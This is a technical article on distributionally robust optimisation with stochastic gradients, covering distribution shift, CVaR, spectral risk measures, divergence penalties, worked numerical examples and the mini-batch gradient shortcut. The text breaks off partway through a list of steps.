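# Distributionally robust optimisation with stochastic gradients: bias, variance and performance under distribution shift

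## Training against a worst-case reweighting of the data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) fits a statistical model to perform acceptably across a family of data distributions, including ones that differ from the training distribution. In the most common version in machine learning, each distribution in the family assigns different weights to the same training examples, and training minimises the loss under whichever allowed weights make it largest. The idea comes from operations research, statistics and finance. Machine-learning researchers adopted it because models that do well on average often do badly on particular kinds of people, places or cases.

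### Good on average, poor on a group

The ordinary way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The model has parameters $w$, and for each of the $n$ training examples a loss $\ell_i(w)$ measures how wrong its prediction is. ERM looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(w).$$

ERM weights every example by $1/n$, so a group that supplies a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the weight in the objective. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) describes a health-risk model trained on data from academic medical centres. A minority group makes up 10% of those data but 30% of the region where doctors will use the model. Suppose the model errs on 5% of majority patients and 40% of minority patients. Its error rate is then 8.5% on the training mixture and 15.5% in the region, and the two rates differ only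 because the group proportions do. Reducing the minority's error rate by one percentage point lowers the training average by a ninth as much as the same reduction for the majority, so ERM gives little weight to the larger error.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard models by ERM for *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, and reported the results by group. A classifier of toxic online comments was 92.2% accurate overall but 56.0% accurate on the worst group, where groups depend on which demographic identity a comment mentions. A model that classifies land use from satellite images scored 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, which had far fewer training images.

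Large-scale pretraining has not removed the problem. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) tested TabPFN-3, a pretrained model for spreadsheet-like data, on simulated data with four groups. Two majority groups each supplied 45% of the training examples and two minority groups each supplied 5%, while the test set had equal numbers from all four. The model's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% on the worst group.

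Repeated retraining can also widen the gap. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, considered services such as speech recognition, which work well overall but make many more errors on minority accents. Users who get bad results tend to leave, so the next round of training contains fewer of them. In one of their simulations, two equally large groups start with similar, high accuracy. One group loses a few users by chance, ERM shifts the decision boundary in favour of the other, and after 500 rounds of retraining the first group has almost vanished from the data.

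### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference in distribution between the training data and the data a model is later used on. Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the label, $P$ is the training distribution, and a prime marks whatever has changed. The table follows the layout of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), which separates the main kinds of shift by the factor that changes.

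| Kind of shift | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation shift | $\sum_k \pi_k P_k(x,y)$ | $\sum_k \pi'_k P_k(x,y)$ |
| Covariate shift | $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ | $P'(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ |
| Label shift | $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$ | $P'(y)\,P(x \mid y)$ |
| Changed label given the input (concept shift) | $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)\,P'(y \mid x)$ |

The health-risk model is a case of subpopulation shift because the training and test data contain the same groups $P_k$ and differ only in the proportions $\pi_k$. If a test group never occurs in the training data, as when a hospital outside the training set adopts the model, Koh and colleagues call the problem domain generalisation.

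Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the input, stays fixed. The standard clinical example is a change in patient demographics, which Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) use in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Label shift changes how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained on data collected up to August, of which 0.1% are pneumonia cases. In January the detector flags 5% of patients because pneumonia has become more common, though X-rays of pneumonia patients look the same as before. The two assumptions conflict because label shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, as when a cough becomes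 stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic.

In the last row, the meaning of the input changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that radiologists might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Real shifts often change both the population and how its features relate to the outcome. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a large American online retailer that predicted which customers would stop buying. The training data covered customers who joined between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the retailer launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion, and the customers it later had to score were a different population. Their behaviour had also changed. Large email discounts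 were associated with a higher risk of leaving before the promotion and a lower risk after it. A neural network's area under the ROC curve (a ranking score where guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1) fell from 0.729 to 0.676.

Practitioners who know the new mixture in advance can reweight the training examples to match it, but they usually don't know it, and collecting labels after deployment takes time. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) describe the robust approach as importance weighting without a known target.

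### The robust objective as a game

Imagine two players. One chooses the parameters $w$ and wants a small loss. The other sees that choice and picks a list of weights $q = (q_1, \dots, q_n)$, non-negative and adding up to one, to make the weighted loss as large as possible. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*, write the game as

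$$\min_w \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\, \ell_i(w) \;-\; \nu\, D(q, \text{uniform}) \Big\}.$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the weights $q$ that the second player can choose. If it contains only the uniform weights $1/n$, the game reduces to ERM. If it contains every possible $q$ and there is no penalty, all the weight goes to the example with the highest loss, and training minimises the maximum loss. Useful sets lie between these extremes. The divergence $D$ is zero at uniform weights and grows as $q$ moves away from them. The shift cost $\nu$ multiplies $D$ in the penalty, so a small $\nu$ penalises distant reweightings only lightly. The worst-case weights are those that maximise the inner objective at the current $w$.

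Four examples with losses 1, 1, 1 and 5, whose plain average is 2, show how the uncertainty set and the penalty work together. The set caps each weight at 1/2, twice the uniform weight. Without a penalty, the hardest example gets weight 1/2, the other three share the rest equally, and the robust loss is 3, the average of the worst half of the losses. Subtracting a penalty $\nu D$, where $D = \frac14\sum_i (4q_i - 1)^2/2$ is the χ² divergence from uniform weights and $\nu = 6$, lowers the hardest example's weight to 3/8. The weighted loss is then 2.5 and the penalty is 0.25, so the objective is 2.25. As $\nu$ grows, the weights approach 1/4 each and the objective approaches the ERM value of 2.

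Duchi and Namkoong replace the divergence penalty with a constraint, allowing every $q$ with $D(q, \text{uniform}) \le \rho$. The radius $\rho$ sets the level of robustness. In the example, the penalised weights have a divergence of 1/24, so a radius of 1/24 produces the same weights. However, this match holds only for those losses. If all four losses double, the penalised form raises the weight on the hardest example from 3/8 to 1/2, because the gain from shifting weight doubles while the penalty for it stays the same. The constrained form leaves that weight at 3/8. The effect of a given shift cost therefore depends on the scale of the losses, which matters once training starts to shrink them.

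In the constrained form, if the test distribution is one of the reweightings in the set, the expected test loss cannot exceed the robust loss, and the robust solution makes this bound as low as possible. Hashimoto and colleagues used this guarantee to protect groups that nobody has identified. A large enough set contains the distribution of every group above some minimum share of the population, so the robust loss bounds each group's loss. Duchi and Namkoong note that the formulation does not guarantee better results than ERM when the shift is milder than the worst case. Their robust models usually had lower losses on hard cases but somewhat worse average performance.

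Reweighting the training data can represent some of the shifts in the table better than others. Mehta and colleagues treat their objective as a special case of subpopulation shift in which each training example is its own group. Reweighting can also represent covariate and label shift, as long as the training set contains the inputs and labels that become common later. It can only partly represent a change in the label for the same input, because it cannot change the labels of training examples.

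### What stochastic gradient descent needs

Most training algorithms minimise an objective $F(w)$ by taking repeated steps against its gradient $\nabla F(w)$, the direction in which it rises fastest. For ERM the exact gradient is an average of $n$ separate gradients, so each step requires a full pass through the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead computes an estimate $g$ of the gradient from a few random examples and updates $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (2018) traces SGD to work by Robbins and Monro in 1951.

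The estimate should be right on average and not too noisy. Its mean squared error separates into exactly these two requirements:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g - \nabla F(w)\|^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}[g] - \nabla F(w)\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

This follows from writing $g - \nabla F$ as $(g - \mathbb{E}[g]) + (\mathbb{E}[g] - \nabla F)$ and expanding the square. The second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term also averages to zero.

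Stochastic gradients are unbiased for ERM. A uniformly random draw picks each example with probability $1/n$, so the expected value of $\nabla \ell_i(w)$ is $\frac1n\sum_i \nabla \ell_i(w)$, which is the ERM gradient. An average over a batch of $m$ draws has the same expected value, and if the draws are independent its variance is $m$ times smaller. This argument fails for robust objectives because the worst-case weight of each example depends on all $n$ losses, and a batch includes only $m$ of them.

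Zero-mean noise in the gradient estimates cancels over many steps if the step size shrinks; with a fixed step size, the iterates keep fluctuating around the solution. A persistent bias shifts the solution itself, and smaller steps do not correct this. For example, if $F(w) = w^2/2$, the gradient is $w$. If the gradient estimate averages $w + b$, the updates settle where $w + b = 0$, at $-b$ instead of the true minimum at 0.

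SGD can still tolerate some bias. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) shows that SGD can reach the same accuracy as with unbiased estimates when the bias is no larger than the gradient itself, because such a bias shrinks with the gradient near a minimum. A biased estimate can even be better early in training. In the experiments of *Bias-Variance Tradeoff in a Sliding Window Implementation of the Stochastic Gradient Algorithm* (2019), a biased estimator with little noise performed best in the early iterations, and the unbiased estimators overtook it later, with the noisier ones taking longer.

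Results on convergence rest on four properties of the loss function, which *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) defines formally. For a differentiable function $h$ and any two points $u$ and $v$:

- Convex: the graph never falls below a tangent, $h(u) \ge h(v) + \nabla h(v)\cdot(u - v)$, so every local minimum is a global one.
- $L$-smooth: the gradient changes by at most $L\|u - v\|$ between the points, so it has no sudden turns.
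- $\mu$-strongly convex: the graph rises above each tangent by at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\|u - v\|^2$, which rules out more than one minimiser.
- $G$-Lipschitz: the value changes by at most $G\|u - v\|$.

Least squares and logistic regression have convex losses, unlike deep neural networks, and adding a ridge penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ makes these losses strongly convex. The robust objective inherits convexity from the individual losses, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. It can still lose smoothness. Without a penalty on the reweighting, the worst-case weights can jump when two losses swap ranks, which puts a kink in the objective.

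### From inventories and portfolios to machine learning

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits Herbert Scarf with the first distributionally robust model. In 1958 Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Soyster proposed a stricter variant, now called robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and guards against the worst value of each unknown quantity. It attracted little interest until the late 1990s, when Ben-Tal, Nemirovski, El Ghaoui and others developed it much further. Because guarding against every value in a set can be very conservative, researchers returned to worst cases over distributions. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed using the set of all distributions within a given divergence of the observed data. The radius $\rho$ above is the size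 of such a set.

Researchers in finance arrived at the same mathematics by studying risk. In 1999 Artzner and colleagues listed axioms that a sensible measure of portfolio risk should satisfy. Any measure that satisfies them, along with a technical continuity condition, is a worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst fraction of cases, is one such measure, and machine learning researchers later adopted it as a training objective.

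In statistics, "robust" has an older and almost opposite meaning. Huber and others wanted estimates that a few outliers could not distort, which means giving suspicious points less influence, whereas DRO gives high-loss points more. Kuhn and colleagues note that many of the classical robust estimators result from optimising for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst.

A prominent alternative to divergence sets is the Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution reachable from the data by moving probability mass a limited distance. The second player can therefore move data points to places where no example was observed. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that this is attractive, but add that such problems have tractable reformulations only in restricted cases and still take a lot of computation to solve. The methods in the following sections leave every data point where it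 is and change only its weight. The second player then has only $n$ weights to choose, but a group with no examples in the training set has weight zero under every $q$.

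## CVaR, spectral risks and f-divergence penalties

Robust objectives differ in which weights the second player may choose and in the penalty for each reweighting. The table compares them on five training examples with losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which have mean 4 and variance 10. It gives the worst-case weights and the value of each objective. For the two penalised objectives, the value is the weighted loss minus the penalty.

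| Objective | Weights on losses 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 4 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0, 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 7 |
| 2-extremile | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 5.6 |
| Exponential spectral risk, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.26, 0.38 | 5.66 |
| χ² penalty, $\nu = 10$ | 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.32 | 4.5 |
| KL penalty, $\nu = 10$ | 0.140, 0.155, 0.171, 0.189, 0.345 | 4.56 |

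### CVaR and the average top-k loss

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at tail fraction $\alpha$, the average of the worst $\alpha$ share of the losses, has no penalty and a cap on every weight:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \max_q \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \ell_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n},\; \sum_i q_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

The second player does best by giving the full cap to the highest loss, then to the next highest, and so on until the weights add up to one. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $n = 5$ the cap is 1/2, so the two highest losses, 10 and 4, each get weight 1/2 and CVaR is 7.

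If $k = \alpha n$ is a whole number, CVaR is the mean of the $k$ largest losses, known as the average top-k loss. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as a training objective. Setting $k = n$ gives ERM and $k = 1$ gives the maximum loss. If $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, the last example in the tail gets the remaining weight. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the cap is 2/3, so the loss of 10 gets 2/3, the loss of 4 gets 1/3, and CVaR is 8. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to finite samples, where such splits are common.

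In earlier work, Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, had shown how to compute CVaR by minimising over a single threshold $\eta$ instead of maximising over $n$ weights:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i=1}^n (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \Big\}, \qquad (a)_+ = \max(a, 0).$$

The proof takes one line. For any threshold and any allowed weights,

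$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i = \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i - \eta) \le \eta + \sum_i q_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+ .$$

Both inequalities become equalities when $q$ is the worst case and $\eta$ is at the edge of the tail. In the example, thresholds of 2 and 5 both give 7.5, while every threshold from 3 to 4 gives 7. The best threshold is a $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the losses, known in finance as the value at risk.

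If $\eta$ is treated as a parameter alongside $w$, the right-hand side is an average over examples, so a single random example gives an unbiased gradient. It is also jointly convex in $w$ and $\eta$ when the losses are convex. Fan and colleagues interpret the formula as subtracting $\eta$ from each individual loss and setting negative results to zero. Examples that the model already fits well then contribute nothing, whereas minimising the ERM objective can still improve them slightly at the expense of large errors elsewhere. On their synthetic classification problems with 200 points, intermediate values of $k$ gave the lowest error rates. At the extremes, minimising the average loss led to errors on small clusters, and minimising the maximum loss made the classifier follow outliers.

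### Spectral risk measures

CVaR treats all the losses in the tail alike and ignores the rest. A spectral risk measure can grade them instead. Sort the losses as $\ell_{(1)} \le \dots \le \ell_{(n)}$ and fix a spectrum, a list of weights $0 \le \sigma_1 \le \dots \le \sigma_n$ that add up to one. The risk is

$$R_\sigma(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, \ell_{(i)}.$$

The spectrum of CVaR is a run of zeros followed by $k$ entries of $1/k$. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*, also study two spectra that rise gradually:

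$$\text{extremile: } \sigma_i = \Big(\frac{i}{n}\Big)^b - \Big(\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^b, \qquad \text{exponential: } \sigma_i = \frac{e^{\gamma i/n} - e^{\gamma (i-1)/n}}{e^{\gamma} - 1},$$

with $b \ge 1$ and $\gamma > 0$. For a whole number $b$, the extremile is the expected maximum of $b$ losses drawn at random with replacement. All $b$ draws fall among the $i$ lowest losses with probability $(i/n)^b$, so $\sigma_i$ is the probability that the largest draw has rank $i$. Two draws from the five losses have an expected maximum of 5.6. In the exponential spectrum, which also appears in models of margin requirements at futures clearinghouses, each weight is $e^{\gamma/n}$ times the one before, a factor of 1.49 in the table. Both spectra approach uniform weights, and hence ERM, as $b$ falls to 1 or $\gamma$ to 0.

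A spectral risk can be written as a game in which the second player assigns the entries of $\sigma$ to the examples in any order, or uses a weighted average of several such assignments. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(\sigma)$ is then the convex hull of all permutations of $\sigma$, known as the permutahedron. The weighted loss is linear in $q$, so some permutation attains its maximum. That permutation gives larger weights to larger losses, since otherwise swapping two weights would raise the total, and the maximum is therefore $R_\sigma$. A list of weights belongs to $\mathcal{P}(\sigma)$ exactly when, for every $j$, the sum of its $j$ largest entries is at most the sum of the $j$ largest entries of $\sigma$. For CVaR, this condition reduces to the cap of $1/(\alpha n)$ on each weight.

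The spectrum must be nondecreasing, because otherwise the sorted sum is no longer a maximum over permutations and convexity can fail. The $k$-th largest loss, for example, puts all its weight on one rank. Fan and colleagues write it as a difference of two convex functions, which is not convex in general.

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, built spectral risks by combining simpler risk measures, and on a finite sample every spectral risk is a mixture of CVaRs. Let $A_k$ be the average of the $k$ largest losses and set $\sigma_0 = 0$. Then

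$$R_\sigma(\ell) = \sum_{k=1}^n \theta_k A_k, \qquad \theta_k = k\,(\sigma_{n-k+1} - \sigma_{n-k}).$$

The coefficients $\theta_k$ sum to one, and they are non-negative because the spectrum never decreases. In the example, $A_1$ to $A_5$ are 10, 7, 5.67, 4.75 and 4, and the 2-extremile mixes them with coefficients 0.08, 0.16, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.20, which again gives 5.6. Results about CVaR therefore often apply to other objectives. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) uses a closely related decomposition to extend its bound on mini-batch bias from CVaR to χ² constraints.

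### Divergence penalties

With an f-divergence penalty and no other limit on the weights, the objective is

$$\max_{q} \Big\{ \sum_i q_i \ell_i - \frac{\nu}{n} \sum_i f(n q_i) \Big\} = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{\nu}{n} \sum_i f^*\Big(\frac{\ell_i - \eta}{\nu}\Big) \Big\},$$

where $f^*(y) = \max_{t \ge 0}\{ty - f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. Here $\eta$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the condition that the weights add up to one. At the best $\eta$, the worst-case weights are $q_i = \frac1n (f^*)'\big((\ell_i - \eta)/\nu\big)$, so each weight depends on the example's own loss and one shared number.

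For the KL divergence, $f(t) = t \log t$ and $f^*(y) = e^{y-1}$. Solving for $\eta$ gives the log-mean-exp formula and exponential weights:

$$\nu \log\Big( \frac1n \sum_i e^{\ell_i/\nu} \Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\nu}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\nu}}.$$

Every example gets positive weight, and the ratio between two examples' weights depends only on the difference between their losses. At $\nu = 10$, the value in the numerical example is $10 \log 1.577 \approx 4.56$. As $\nu$ shrinks towards zero, the value approaches the maximum loss.

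For the χ² divergence, $f(t) = (t-1)^2/2$ and the weights are $q_i = \frac1n\big(1 + (\ell_i - \eta)/\nu\big)_+$. If no weight hits zero, then $\eta$ is the mean loss $\bar\ell$, and

$$q_i = \frac1n\Big(1 + \frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{\nu}\Big), \qquad \text{value} = \bar\ell + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{2\nu}.$$

Moving the weights raises the weighted loss by $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/\nu$, and the penalty subtracts half of that increase. In the example, the weighted loss is 5, the penalty is 0.5 and the value is 4.5. Mehta et al. (2023) use a χ² divergence twice as large as the one here, so $\nu$ here is twice their shift cost.

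Levy and colleagues show that the variance formula holds when $\nu$ is at least the gap between the mean and the smallest loss, which is 3 in the example. At $\nu = 2$ the formula gives the easiest example a weight of −0.1, so a higher loss on that example would lower the objective. The robust objective sets the two lowest weights to zero and puts 0.07, 0.17 and 0.77 on the others, which gives a value of 6.43 instead of 6.5. Nonnegative weights also keep the training problem convex when every loss is convex in $w$. Variance can fail to be convex even then, and *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) proposes the robust objective as a convex substitute for a variance penalty.

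When a radius $\rho$ replaces the penalty, the value becomes $\bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$. At $\rho = 0.05$ it equals 5, the same as the weighted loss under the penalised weights at $\nu = 10$. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses this form to align language models, with the χ² divergence scaled so that its radius is $2\rho$ in the notation here. Kuhn and colleagues show that the formula is always an upper bound on the worst case. The bound is exact when the variance is large enough relative to the radius, a condition that *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) states for maximisation problems. For losses the condition is $\mathrm{Var}(\ell) \ge 2\rho(\bar\ell - \min_i \ell_i)^2$, or $\rho \le 0.56$ in the example. At $\rho = 2$ the uncertainty set contains every possible $q$, so the worst case is 10,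 but the formula gives 10.32, which is more than any of the losses.

Most smooth divergences behave like χ² near uniform weights, and Kuhn and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to show that a small radius then amounts to penalising variance. For the KL penalty the expansion begins

$$\bar\ell + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{2\nu} + \frac{1}{6\nu^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell)^3 + \dots$$

In the example, these terms are 4, 0.5 and 0.06. The third term measures skewness and accounts for nearly all of the gap between the KL and χ² values. The KL penalty gives more weight to a single very large loss than the χ² penalty does.

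### The gradient and its jumps

All these objectives have the same gradient formula. If $q^*$ is the unique list of worst-case weights at $w$, then

$$\nabla F(w) = \sum_{i=1}^n q_i^*\, \nabla \ell_i(w),$$

plus $\mu w$ if there is a ridge penalty. The weights change with $w$, yet their derivatives do not appear. To see why, freeze $q^*$ and let $h(w')$ be the penalised weighted loss at other parameters $w'$. The robust objective $F$ is a maximum over all allowed weights, so $F(w') \ge h(w')$ everywhere, with equality at $w$. The difference $F - h$ therefore has a minimum at $w$, where its gradient must be zero. Danskin's theorem guarantees that $F$ is differentiable there when the worst-case weights are unique.

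Without a penalty, this uniqueness fails at ties. Suppose the model changes so that the loss of 3 rises and the loss of 4 falls until they swap ranks. Under CVaR at $\alpha = 0.4$, a weight of 0.5 moves from one example to the other when they cross, and the gradient jumps by half the difference between their gradients. Under the 2-extremile, the jump is smaller because only 0.08 moves, the difference between neighbouring entries of the spectrum. At the tie, any mixture of the gradients from the two orderings is a subgradient, the slope of some line or plane that touches the objective from below. Mehta and colleagues show in the 2022 paper that the full set of subgradients is the convex hull of the gradients from all valid orderings.

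A positive $\nu$ removes the jumps because the penalty curves upwards in every direction, leaving one best $q$ that moves continuously with the losses. For the χ² penalty,

$$\|q^*(\ell) - q^*(\ell')\|_2 \le \frac{1}{n\nu}\|\ell - \ell'\|_2 .$$

This follows from the Lipschitz bound that Mehta and colleagues prove for strongly convex penalties, and it also holds on a spectral set. For KL the constant is $1/\nu$, because $t \log t$ curves less at large weights.

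The gradient of the robust objective changes both because the individual gradients change and because the weights do. If each loss is $G$-Lipschitz and $L$-smooth, Levy and colleagues show that the χ²-penalised objective is $(L + G^2/\nu)$-smooth. The second term grows as $\nu$ shrinks, so the gradient can change faster when the penalty is weaker. They prove the same smoothness constant for CVaR with an added KL penalty, which lowers the value of CVaR by at most $\nu\log(1/\alpha)$, or about 0.09 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\nu = 0.1$. A radius constraint alone does not guarantee smoothness. When all the losses are equal, every $q$ within the radius is a worst case, and $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$ has a kink.

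### Finding the weights by sorting and pooling

Computing the worst-case weights is easy for a spectrum alone, which needs only a sort, or for a penalty alone, which needs one number $\eta$. A spectral set with a penalty combines the two. Mehta and colleagues turn that problem into one over $n$ ordered numbers:

$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{P}(\sigma)} \Big\{ \sum_i q_i \ell_i - \frac{\nu}{n}\sum_i f(nq_i) \Big\} = \min_{c_1 \le \dots \le c_n} \sum_{i=1}^n \Big[ \sigma_i c_i + \frac{\nu}{n} f^*\Big(\frac{\ell_{(i)} - c_i}{\nu}\Big) \Big].$$

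The method splits each loss into a part $c_i$, which the spectrum weights, and a remainder, which the penalty weights. The best split keeps the $c_i$ in the same order as the losses. Finding it is an isotonic regression problem, which means fitting numbers under an order constraint, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves it exactly in one pass.

For the χ² penalty, the algorithm works as follows:

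1. Sort the losses and compute the unconstrained solution $c_i = \ell_{(i)} - \nu(n\sigma_i - 1)$ for each rank.
2. Go through the ranks from lowest to highest. Whenever a value is no larger than the one before it, merge the two into a block and replace both with their average. If the merged block violates the order with its own predecessor, merge again.
3. Convert the final values to weights, $q_{(i)} = \frac1n\big(1 + (\ell_{(i)} - c_i)/\nu\big)$.

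For the 2-extremile with $\nu = 5$, step 1 gives 5, 4, 3, 2 and 6. Averaging the first two values gives 4.5, including the third gives 4, and including the fourth gives 3.5. The last value, 6, is larger than 3.5, so it stays separate. The weights are 0.10, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.36. The weighted loss is 5.4, and subtracting a penalty of 0.5 gives an objective of 4.9.

The blocks show where the spectrum restricts the second player. With the χ² penalty alone, the example with a loss of 10 would get a weight of 0.44. The spectrum allows at most 0.36, so that example forms its own block at the limit, and the other four share the remaining 0.64 according to the penalty. At $\nu = 2$ no examples merge, and the weights equal the spectrum. At $\nu = 10$ all five examples merge into one block, and the weights match the χ² row of the table because those weights already lie inside the set.

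The same procedure works for KL with a different merging rule. The algorithm takes the total weight that the spectrum assigns to a block's ranks and divides it among the block's losses in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\nu}$. To merge two blocks, it needs only each block's sum of these exponentials and sum of spectrum entries. Sorting takes $O(n \log n)$ operations and pooling takes $O(n)$, so evaluating the $n$ losses and their gradients usually takes most of the time needed to compute a full gradient.

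### A bound for every large enough subgroup

CVaR bounds the average loss of every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. Let $S$ be a subgroup with $|S| \ge \alpha n$. Give each member the weight $1/|S|$ and everyone else zero. Since $1/|S| \le 1/(\alpha n)$, these weights respect the cap, and therefore

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \ell_i \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell).$$

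The proof doesn't depend on how the group is defined, so groups can overlap, and *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes CVaR as a way to protect unknown groups. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) defines fairness in terms of performance for the worst-off $\alpha n$ examples. The bound also covers intersections of groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) considers patients in a dataset on the blood thinner warfarin, where the smallest racial group among those aged 50 or over makes up 5%, and sets $\alpha$ to that share.

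The same work proposes the reverse calculation, which fixes an acceptable loss and finds the smallest subgroup size for which the worst-case mean loss stays below it. For the five losses and a limit of 6, this size is $\alpha = 0.53$, so no subgroup with at least 53% of the weight can have a mean loss above 6.

A χ² constraint gives a similar guarantee with a looser bound. A group with share $\alpha$ has a χ² divergence of $\frac12(\frac1\alpha - 1)$ from the whole, so the radius must be at least that large to include it. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) use $\rho = \frac12(\frac1\alpha - 1)^2$, which is larger still when $\alpha$ is below one half. They prove that the worst group's loss is at most CVaR, which in turn is at most the χ² value. For the five losses at $\alpha = 0.4$, CVaR is 7, and the χ² value is 7.86 with the smallest sufficient radius and 8.68 with theirs. *Contextures*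 (2025) restates the guarantee for a wider family of divergences, provided the smallest group makes up at most about 37% of the population.

Even the CVaR bound can be far above the loss of any real group. It is exact if some group consists of the worst $\alpha$ share of examples, as a group containing the losses 4 and 10 does here. For non-negative losses in general, *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) gives the range

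$$\bar\ell \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) \;\le\; \frac{\bar\ell}{\alpha}.$$

The upper end is attainable. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of every group, and each error counts as a loss of 1. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ then averages the loss over the errors alone and equals 1, ten times the error rate of the worst group. The bound also concerns the observed sample. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any estimate of the population's CVaR from $n$ examples errs by at least order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, so small groups are hard to protect with little data.

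*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) attributes much of the looseness to random noise. CVaR selects examples with high observed loss, including those where the loss is high only by chance, whereas a group defined by its inputs $x$ also contains examples whose loss is low by chance. The paper instead takes CVaR of the conditional expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]$, which averages over the possible labels for each input. If the classifier above has a 10% chance of error on every input, this version equals 0.1 at any $\alpha$. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) proves the matching inequality for policy effects: the worst average effect over all subpopulations of a given size is at least as bad as the worst over those defined by observed features.

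The tighter objective is harder to estimate because most datasets contain only one label per input. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume the expected loss varies smoothly with $x$, and their guarantee converges slowly when $x$ has many dimensions. They also assume $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in every group. Their extension for unmeasured factors that change the labels gives only an upper bound, whose tightness depends on how strongly those factors affect the labels.

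## Bias and variance of the mini-batch gradient

The exact gradient of a robust objective requires all $n$ training losses. The obvious shortcut is to treat each small batch as if it were the whole dataset:

1. Draw $m$ examples at random and compute their losses.
2. Find the worst-case weights $q^*$ within the batch, with $m$ in place of $n$ in the objective. For CVaR, each weight can then be at most $1/(\alpha m)$.
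3. Take a step against the weighted gradient $g = \sum_i q_i^* \nabla \ell_i(w)$.

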